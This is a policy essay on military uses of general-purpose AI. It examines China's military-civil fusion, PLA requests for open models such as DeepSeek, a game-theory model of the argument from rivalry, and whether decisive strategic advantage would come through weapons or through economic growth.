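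General AI would also have more military value than biological weapons, whose low value made all the treaty's other weaknesses tolerable. Most states kept to the biological treaty without inspections because they did not badly want the weapons, and those that suspected cheating could rely on other forces to deter an attack. A government that suspected a rival of secretly using general AI for war planning would risk much more by keeping its own promise.

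## China's military-civil fusion and the argument from rivalry

American officials who want the armed forces to have the best AI usually point to China. The Chinese government has an official policy, known as military-civil fusion, of bringing civilian technology and the military together. If the policy works, an American programme that stayed out of military work might only give China an advantage.

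### How the policy developed

Chinese leaders have pursued some version of this idea for decades. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, which would help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Under Hu's successor, Xi Jinping, its main aim has been to strengthen the armed forces through civilian firms and universities.

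Xi made the policy a national strategy and in 2017 set up a central commission, which he led, to oversee it. That October the Communist Party added the policy to its constitution. In a speech to the party congress, Xi promised to "build integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities".

McFaul and colleagues note that Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public, for unclear reasons, but that its goals have not changed. Xi's longer phrase has remained in official use, appearing in the report to the 2022 party congress and in the party's October 2025 proposals for the current five-year plan.

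The government's main tools are:

- common technical standards, so that parts made for civilian customers also fit military equipment
- joint laboratories, such as one that the search company Baidu set up with CETC, a state-owned maker of military electronics
- investment funds for companies that do both kinds of work
- public procurement websites, where private firms can find and bid for military contracts.

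### Who sells AI to the Chinese armed forces

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published between January 2023 and December 2024. They counted AI broadly, including drones, simulators and data systems as well as language models. In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more:

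| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Total value, where published | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The companies in the last row make up 72% of these suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these companies started after 2010. But the group won only 26% of the money, and 11 of the 15 busiest suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with long-standing defence ties. New firms have therefore entered the market without displacing the old arms makers.

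Companies with "no state ownership" can still have ties to the state. A former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute created Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker in this group, and two regional governments invested in it. Its sale of a combat drone to the PLA's missile force is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system.

Some civilian universities also won contracts. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of Chinese defence research rated "low risk", won five. One was for software to help unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings.

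The notices with a published price add up to $535.5 million over two years. This total is less than the $800 million ceiling on the Pentagon's four AI agreements of July 2025, but it excludes all secret contracts. McFaul and colleagues warn that their sample may not represent Chinese military purchasing as a whole.

A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 PLA requests from the same two years to see what the PLA asked for, instead of who won contracts. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapons system. The PLA described sensitive needs in surprising detail, including the need to find American ships and submarines. The researchers think it did so to attract commercial firms, because the state arms makers had struggled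 with AI.

### Requests that name DeepSeek and other models

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and the PLA has begun to ask for these models by name. The requests below come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which reports on a congressional investigation.

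| Date | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek, among others |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting and analysis of flight paths | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
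| May 2026 | Models to write software and build agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

The listed uses range from medical paperwork to cyberattack, much like the Pentagon's. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of documents naming DeepSeek within six months, and private firms had won most of the contracts. A request shows only what a unit wanted to buy, and the congressional investigators did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

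Chinese military experts disagree about the model's value. Some praise it for running on modest Chinese-made chips. Others report that a smaller version sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and worry that an enemy could study or manipulate an open model.

The companies have said little, and some deny any military role. DeepSeek and the state arms maker Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions about military use, and Alibaba did not respond to questions about Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services.

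In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of "Chinese military companies", which now has 188 entries. Liu (2026) reports in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* that both firms strongly rejected the label. Alibaba threatened legal action, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026).

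The requests for Qwen are consistent with Alibaba's denial, because Qwen is an open model and a PLA unit can hire a contractor to install it without asking Alibaba. Chinese military researchers did the same with Meta's Llama, and nobody took that as proof that Meta worked for the PLA. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that they have also trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The requests are good evidence of military use but only weakly suggest that the companies took part.

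The congressional investigators reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. From this they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit have a line of communication, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

### Whether fusion works

Some American officials have described fusion as a system that can take any technology from any company. In January 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". Farrow, a US Air Force officer, argues in *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* that the policy lets Beijing convert civilian investment into military applications quickly and efficiently.

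CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by the analysts Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, disputes much of this. They found no Chinese law that requires companies to take part. The investor Peter Thiel had claimed that a constitutional amendment required it, but the amendment was to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members and lists fusion among many strategies. Legislators had been trying to write a law on fusion since 2012 but had not finished it.

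Other Chinese laws do oblige companies, in very broad terms, to help with national security. Kania and Laskai also accept that, even without a law, the party could force a company to hand over a technology. But they doubt that force could build a working partnership, since most weapons need parts and expertise from thousands of suppliers. Companies can also stall. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it gave them paper printouts.

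They describe fusion as mostly an aspiration and a response to weakness. State arms makers protected their monopolies, military licences were hard to get, and civilian customers often paid better. Chinese experts estimated that only 2% of private high-tech firms did any defence work in 2019, up from less than 1% in 2010. Beijing and its partners had announced more than 35 investment funds worth about $68.5 billion, but some funds apparently never raised or spent all the money they claimed.

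The more recent CSET figures suggest some progress. The 243 companies are still a tiny share of China's technology sector, which is consistent with the 2% estimate, but they show that private firms can now regularly win military AI work. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the policy caused this or the firms simply saw a growing market. Kania's emphasis had also changed by 2023. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), testimony to a congressional commission, she called fusion a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy and thought it might matter most in new fields such as AI.

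Open models may have made the old barriers less important. Private firms need a licence to build missiles, and in 2021 the rules barred companies with foreign investors from getting one. A PLA unit can simply download an open language model, though it still has to make the model useful. The Decoder, citing an analysis by CSET researchers, reports that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the secret data needed to train military AI, such as the radar signatures of enemy weapons.

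### How far American practice still differs

Kania and Laskai point out that Chinese experts used the term "military-civil fusion" for the American system too and considered it the most advanced in the world. China copied some of its tools from that system. The PLA has held technology contests like those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and set up an office in Shenzhen much like the Pentagon unit that buys from technology start-ups.

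The American and Chinese systems became more alike in 2026, as the Pentagon hurried to adopt companies' newest models and the Genesis Mission brought together civilian science and nuclear weapons laboratories. Hegseth claimed roughly the power that Pompeo had attributed to Beijing when he threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits.

The biggest remaining difference is what a company can do when it disagrees with the government. Anthropic refused in public, sued the government and won one of its two cases. Kania and Laskai considered this kind of legal protection the most important part of the American model, because firms cooperate more readily with a state that cannot simply take their technology. But the consequences Anthropic faced may discourage other companies from relying on that protection. American reporters can also sue to obtain copies of military contracts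 and publish what they get.

The Pentagon has blacklisted Alibaba and Baidu as companies that contribute to China's defence industrial base. It did so because they are affiliated with the ministry that oversees Chinese technology and industry, according to *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* (Tang, 2026). Chinese and American companies have become harder to contrast, because by a similar test Google and OpenAI would be American military companies, on much stronger evidence.

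### The argument from rivalry

The argument from rivalry is that it is pointless for one state to keep its general-purpose AI apart from military uses if its rival does not. The first state gives up military uses of its best AI, while its rival gains military uses of its own and has no reason to stop.

**Example – Two states and one choice**

Two rival states each choose to separate or fuse. A state that separates keeps its armed forces from using its civilian AI, and a state that fuses lets them use all of it. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better.

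| | B separates | B fuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A separates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A fuses** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B separates, A gets 4 by fusing and 3 by separating. If B fuses, A gets 1 by fusing and 0 by separating. So A should fuse whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs and should fuse too. Both end up with 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both separated.

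Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments could both prefer to keep civilian and military AI separate and still fuse them. A promise to separate them does not help, since each side gains by breaking it.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 4 for fusing alone. Suppose that payoff is only 2, perhaps because the military gain is modest and the state's companies lose foreign customers. If B separates, A now does better by separating too, getting 3 instead of 2, but if B fuses, A should still fuse. Both separating is now stable, because neither side gains by switching alone, but both fusing is still stable too.

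Which outcome the states reach then depends on trust. Let *p* be the chance, in A's judgement, that B will separate. If A separates, it can expect 3*p*. If it fuses, it can expect 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Separating is better when 3*p* is more than *p* + 1, which means that *p* has to be above 50%. The same calculation with other values shows how quickly a larger gain from fusing alone makes separation too risky:

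| What a state gets by fusing alone | How sure it must be that the rival will separate |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | More than 40% |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 2.5 | More than 67% |
| 2.9 | More than 91% |
| 3 or more | No level of confidence is enough |

The argument from rivalry therefore depends partly on how well fusion works. A country that fuses alone gains a lot if Farrow is right about fusion's efficiency, but less if Kania and Laskai's picture from 2021 still holds. Officials who exaggerate the rival's fusion also lower their own side's estimate of *p*, which can lead them to reject a separation that would have been stable.

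A government can try to reduce what its rival gains from military-civil fusion. Kania and Laskai thought American policy could discourage Chinese firms with global ambitions from military work, because they have overseas business to lose. A blacklist could do this, but only if a company can stay off it by refusing such work. Alibaba cannot easily end its dealings with the ministry that regulates it, so the stated grounds for listing it would still apply even if it turned down every military contract.

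Today both countries are close to the bottom right of the first table, where both fuse. Even if fusing while the other separates were worth only 2, the first state to separate would have its payoff drop from 1 to 0 until the other followed. Both would have to move at about the same time, unless one of them could accept the risk of going first, as Nixon could with biological weapons.

### What each side can see

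So far each state has chosen once. Real rivals choose again every year, and each can respond to what it sees.

**Example – How long a secret lasts**

The payoffs in the first table, including the 4 for fusing alone, can also be treated as yearly. Both states start by separating, and each will fuse for good if it catches the other fusing. Ten years of mutual separation give each state 30.

If A fuses secretly and B finds out after one year, A gets 4 for that year and 1 for each of the other nine, for a total of 13. If B takes seven years to find out, A gets 28 for those years and 3 for the rest, for a total of 31. A therefore gains from secret fusion only if B doesn't discover it for most of the decade.

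Quick detection can therefore keep separation stable even when each side is tempted to fuse alone. This fails if both sides know which year will be the last, since neither can punish the other for cheating that year. It also fails if one year of secret fusing gives a lead so large that the rival can no longer respond.

Outsiders can rarely see what a general model is being used for, but large-scale fusion leaves evidence. The PLA has to tell companies what it wants to buy, and Hegseth published his order to the American forces. Probasco and colleagues note, however, that the Chinese requests they studied are no longer online.

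Outsiders can see almost no evidence that a state has kept general-purpose AI out of military use. If China stopped publishing requests for DeepSeek, American analysts could not tell whether the PLA had stopped using the model or had only stopped publishing the requests. A state that separated civilian and military AI in good faith would struggle to prove it, and its rival might combine them anyway out of caution. This difficulty supports the argument from rivalry better than any claim that China's system is unusually efficient.

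### Which kinds of separation the argument reaches

The argument treats military use as a single choice, but the benefits vary by use. It fits cyber operations well, since a state that gives up AI there may lose secrets to a rival that does not. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only five months earlier, by the committees' count. Withholding such models from American cyber forces would not have denied China's forces the same ability for long.

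The argument from rivalry hardly applies to mass surveillance of Americans. If the PLA uses DeepSeek to plan cyberattacks, that gives the Pentagon no new reason to track American citizens. The argument applies partly to lethal autonomous warfare. An army that faces faster machines may feel it has to match them, but its own weapons do not become more reliable because a rival uses unreliable ones.

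The players in the example are also states, not companies or laboratories. If one American programme refuses military work while its competitors supply the Pentagon, the country has still fused civilian and military AI, as happened when the Pentagon replaced Claude. But if a national AGI project with no close competitor kept the armed forces out, the whole country would be separating the two, and the argument from rivalry would apply to the project in full.

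## Whether decisive advantage comes through weapons or through the economy

The argument from rivalry assumes that a state loses something vital if it keeps its best AI away from its armed forces. Whether that is true depends on how AI would make a state dominant. A lead in AI might produce better weapons, or it might make one country so rich that its rivals could no longer compete.

This kind of dominance is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one if its lead in technology and other respects is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Tom Davidson starts from this definition in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. The definition covers the ability to dominate, whether or not the actor uses it, so a rival can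 take little comfort from the leader's good intentions, which may change after the next election.

A government that fears falling behind has a reason to put military work first if decisive advantage comes through weapons. But if the advantage comes through the economy, even a programme that makes only medicines and factory robots could give its country decisive power over others.

### New weapons and cyberattack

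Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case that decisive advantage comes through weapons in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The two armies were about the same size, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

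Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Billions of automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in that time and produce swarms of drones, superhuman hacking and weapons nobody has thought of yet.

The Gulf War shows how much an existing gap in technology can matter. It is weaker evidence of how quickly a country could open one, because the coalition had spent decades building the weapons and training people to use them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

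Jim Mitre, who with Joel Predd wrote RAND's paper on AGI's five security problems, described a narrower possibility to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. An AGI might find flaws in an enemy's networks so well that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to respond with a cyberattack of its own. General-purpose models are already strong at cyber operations, so this is the most plausible of the wonder weapons. But the enemy may still have missiles after such a strike.

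*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others with cyberweapons or advanced drones, but its rivals' nuclear weapons would still deter it from going too far. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome those nuclear weapons as well. Against a nuclear-armed rival, only a strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

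### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, called a second-strike capability. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, the policy analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe three ways a state could take this ability away from a rival:

- destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack
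- disable the networks that carry launch orders
- build missile defences that can stop whatever survives.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar hardly penetrates seawater. They are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint clues to their location from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

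Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, since software can learn to recognise the trucks in satellite images. But here too the defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require AI as good as the attacker's, such as netting over roads, dummy trucks and driving under cloud.

Cutting off the leaders may not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions for what to do if the country is destroyed. Aschenbrenner imagines a superintelligence that deactivates nuclear weapons remotely, but Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib point out in Lawfare that the first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment and that missiles can work with 1950s technology. A worried government could presumably go back to simpler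 equipment that hackers cannot reach.

**Example – Why 99% is not enough**

An attacker has to destroy 12 submarines and 100 mobile launchers at the same moment. It has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, its chance of destroying all 112 is 0.99¹¹², or about 32%. If it improves its chance against each to 99.9%, the overall chance rises to 89%.

A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so even an 11% chance of missing something is a huge risk. The target numbers are invented, and the real chances would not be independent, because a stolen code might expose every launcher or a good decoy might save many of them.

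The attacker also cannot rehearse the strike on the real targets, because a test could look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Even a leader who believed it might decline to act. The United States, for example, was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and never attacked the Soviet Union.

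Strategists disagree about how much of an enemy's nuclear arsenal a strike must destroy to be worthwhile. Many academics think destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. US policy has long favoured limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that view is right, AI could make a state's nuclear threats more believable well before it enabled the state to disarm an enemy completely.

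### Whether AI could make the strike affordable

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the obstacles to a disarming strike are mostly financial rather than physical. A country could search for submarines with radar and laser satellites, follow them with underwater drones, and put tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop the missiles that survived. These measures have been too expensive, but Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten for the leading country.

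The argument depends on how much each side must spend to offset the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors runs out of money first. If the interceptor costs only $100,000, the side building missiles runs out first.

This illustration uses a 100-fold cut in the interceptor's price because a tenfold cut would only bring it down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys.

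Even a tenfold cut in the cost of rockets would be hard to achieve by automating office work alone. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28% to 48% of their budgets on research and development and another 21% or 22% on administration and sales. If AI made both free, the companies would still have 31% to 51% of their costs, so their rockets would become two or three times cheaper. Pimpale argues that parts would become cheaper too. For example, a device that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Cheaper parts could bring the reduction much closer to tenfold, but every supplier in the chain would have to lower its prices.

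Research could also move faster than navies can respond. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, so that by 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines is due for completion in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. Its designers could not have planned for sensors like these. According to the same paper, AI might also keep providing new ways to retaliate, at the risk of a destabilising arms race.

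Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. If progress takes years, the defender has the easier job, since it only has to keep a few weapons safe. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it within months, dangerous gaps could open before the defender notices. Even then, the leading state would have to build and deploy whatever the AI designed, and its generals would have to trust it.

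### How one economy could outgrow the rest

In a Forethought analysis, Davidson considers whether a country could reach the same dominance without attacking anyone. Economies have recently tended to double about every 30 years, and two that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. AGI combined with robots could change this, because a country could spend its output on building more workers, who would produce the output to build still more. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one, so its lead would widen by itself.

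Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth this much. Trade could also stop one country from outgrowing the rest. The United States produces about 25% of world output, but if all other countries traded freely with each other, they would act as one economy with 75% of world output and grow faster than the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or group of allies would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

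That is less far-fetched than it sounds, since the United States and its allies already have more than half between them. Davidson also notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (It cannot have eight times 25%, but if its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 73%.)

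For simplicity, the example below uses fixed growth rates instead of Davidson's accelerating ones. The leader grows at 30% a year. Davidson calls growth in world output explosive when it exceeds that rate (*Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, 2021).

**Example – From a quarter of the world economy to nine-tenths**

A country that produces 25% of world output produces one-third as much as the rest of the world combined. To reach 90%, it would have to produce nine times as much as the rest of the world, a 27-fold increase in that ratio.

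The country grows by 30% a year and the rest by 3%. Each year the ratio is multiplied by 1.30 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.262. The number of years, *t*, therefore has to satisfy:

1.262ᵗ = 27

*t* = ln 27 ÷ ln 1.262 ≈ 14

The same method gives the results for other growth rates:

| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 20% | 3% | 7 | 22 |
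| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 41 |
| 30% | 3% for five years, then 30% | 5 | Never (the share stays at about 52%) |

In the first row, the other countries produce about 50% more after 14 years than they did at the start. The leader produces about 39 times as much as it did at the start, without using force or breaking a treaty.

The last two rows show that the result depends heavily on whether other countries can copy the technology. If their growth reaches 20%, the leader needs 41 years, almost twice as long as if its own growth fell to 20% and theirs stayed at 3%. If they catch up completely after five years, the leader never gets much past half.

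### Whether the technology would spread

Davidson considers copying the most serious objection to the economic route, and past cases support the objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology that others had already developed. China's DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods.

The leader's own companies would probably spread the technology further. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could make a lot of money by selling advice to, say, German manufacturers. The first advanced robots might then be made in Germany, and those robots could build the next ones there.

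To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales, accept slower growth at home, and replace foreign suppliers. No country can currently make advanced chips alone, and Davidson uses a temporary threefold fall in output to illustrate the damage from a sudden break in trade. A government might accept such a fall if it expected to recover within a year or two. Davidson thinks the most likely version is an alliance led by the United States that extends current controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

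A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies on the forum LessWrong that secrets may become easier to keep once AI systems do all the research, because no human researcher would know enough to leak anything or be worth recruiting as a spy. The argument is stronger for algorithms than for robots, since a buyer can take a robot apart.

Very fast industrial growth would leave rivals less time to copy the leader. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, factories and machines could double in number about once a year. He considers the extreme case of a company that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and tries to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. The company needs nine doublings to reach $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, rivals would surely have comparable AI before it got there, but at one doubling a month it would need only nine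 months. Davidson at first bet against monthly doubling so soon after AGI, but later added that it becomes more plausible if AI systems first improve themselves very rapidly.

### What an economic lead can and cannot buy

A dominant economy does not automatically give a country power over a nuclear-armed rival. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea but still cannot make it do much against its will. The American economy is also about 15 times the size of Russia's. By Bostrom's definition, a country with 90% of world output might still not have a decisive advantage.

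A country that produces nine times as much as everyone else combined can spend 2% of its output on its armed forces and match a world that spends 18%. Such a country could afford the satellites and interceptors Pimpale describes even if AI made them only slightly cheaper. Aschenbrenner likewise expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. An economic lead may therefore still result in weapons, but the leading country can wait to build them until it is already far ahead.

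Putting off military uses too long carries its own risk. In a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that AI looks better suited to production than to war. He thought a company that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's. A country can defend itself better than a company can, but it would still need its existing armed forces to protect its factories and data centres while its economy grew.

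### Why general technologies have spread slowly

Both routes would be slower if AI followed the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that these technologies change the balance of power through slow adoption across a whole economy. A country's gain depends on how many of its industries learn to use the technology well, which takes large numbers of ordinary engineers, so the country that invents it or leads its most prominent industry may not gain the most.

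Ding's cases suggest that economic advantage depends partly on how widely a country uses new technology. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the stronger economic power, partly because it trained many mechanical engineers and used machine tools in many industries. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. The United States stayed ahead because its businesses adopted computers more widely.

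In *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the idea to armed forces, with electricity as their main case. They argue that a general-purpose technology affects war broadly, after a long delay, and often indirectly through civilian industry. Navies had electric searchlights in the nineteenth century, but radio and radar came much later. Electricity also made possible the cheap aluminium that air forces needed for their aircraft. Armed forces with a strong electrical industry at home were better placed to benefit.

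The delay was long because factory owners had to reorganise their work. At first many replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same belts and shafts. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until about 20 years later.

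AGI might break this pattern, because it could do much of the work of adoption itself. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but an AGI could draw up the new layout, write the software and teach the staff. It would do the work of the engineers whose scarcity, according to Ding, slows adoption. Software also reaches users faster than wiring did. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, for example, reached most of the department's staff in under a year.

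But an army can use a chatbot without reorganising around it. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it, and compared the problem to serving a feast to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". An AGI would still need other people to approve its security clearance and budget. Mitre likewise told the senators that, historically, adopting a military technology has mattered more than inventing it.

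AGI would probably shorten the delay most in work that people do at a computer, such as research, cyber operations and administration, and less where somebody has to build a power station or retrain a division. An early leader could also damage itself by moving too fast. RAND suggests that a country that adopts advanced AI later but handles the risks better could overtake it.

### Speed, secrecy and the defence ministry

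| | Weapons route | Economic route |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Perhaps months for cyber operations, but years for satellites, submarines or interceptors | About 14 years in the favourable example, and decades if growth is slower or the technology spreads |
| What rivals can see | Little of any work done in software, but much of any large construction | Factories, power stations and trade figures, but not what the leader will do with its wealth |
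| Need for a defence ministry | High, for secret data, testing and control of the forces | Low at first, though the leader needs protection and control over exports |

The fastest part of the weapons route is also the hardest for adversaries to detect. Winter-Levy points out that they might not know if the United States used AI to get more out of intelligence it already collects. They would notice if it filled the sea with sensors or built a huge missile defence system, and would have time to respond.

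Economic growth of 30% a year would be impossible to hide, and rivals would have years to react. Seeing it would give them limited reassurance, because they could watch their own position getting worse every year. Hendrycks and colleagues expect advanced AI chips to become the main measure of economic power, since each additional chip can run more AI workers, but rivals could not tell from a count of chips whether the leader was seeking an advantage through weapons or through the economy.

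### Building weapons first

If decisive advantage comes mainly through the economy, a government has less reason to start its AGI project with weapons. It might do better to assign its best researchers and chips to energy, robots and manufacturing, and spend some of the resulting wealth on defence later. Military work could even slow the government down, because secrecy keeps new methods from civilian industries.

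A government would still need to protect its networks and make sure that its nuclear forces could survive an attack, though neither task requires it to look for a wonder weapon. Cyber operations could bring an advantage much sooner than economic growth could, and a rival could use them to steal the model that the growth depends on.

The case that decisive advantage comes first through weapons is strongest if superintelligence arrives within months of AGI, as Aschenbrenner thinks it might. The leader's economy would hardly have time to grow before new weapons became possible. Even so, most of the weapons he describes need factories, so the leader would have to expand its industry.

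### What a civilian label can promise

The economic route also makes a civilian label less reassuring. Inventors developed the marine chronometer so that merchant ships could work out their longitude, but, as Pruet and colleagues note, it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Those countries would have been no safer for knowing that the chronometer was meant for trade.

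Suppose the United States kept soldiers out of its AGI project and published the project's charter, budget and list of customers. Chinese officials could believe all of it and still calculate, from the first row of the growth table, that they had about 14 years before the United States dominated the world economy. They might fear an America with 90% of world output more than an America with a new missile, because missiles have countermeasures.

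Frightened governments sometimes consider attacking early. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect states to respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This response would depend on how much power the project promised, regardless of which ministry ran it.

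Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if it is mistaken. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat a first strike planned by a superintelligence. But they warn that merely worrying about such a strike may make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also point out that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see a serious danger in the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. They recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient so that rivals would gain less from attacking it.

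A civilian charter still gives a rival that trusts it less reason to expect a surprise attack next year, so the rival can spend the time improving its own AI or protecting its submarines. To ease the longer-term fear, the leader would have to share the growth, for example by selling the technology abroad or allowing foreign factories to use it. In the last row of the growth table, sharing leaves the leader with about half of world output instead of nearly all of it. But any country that receives the technology can also use it for weapons.
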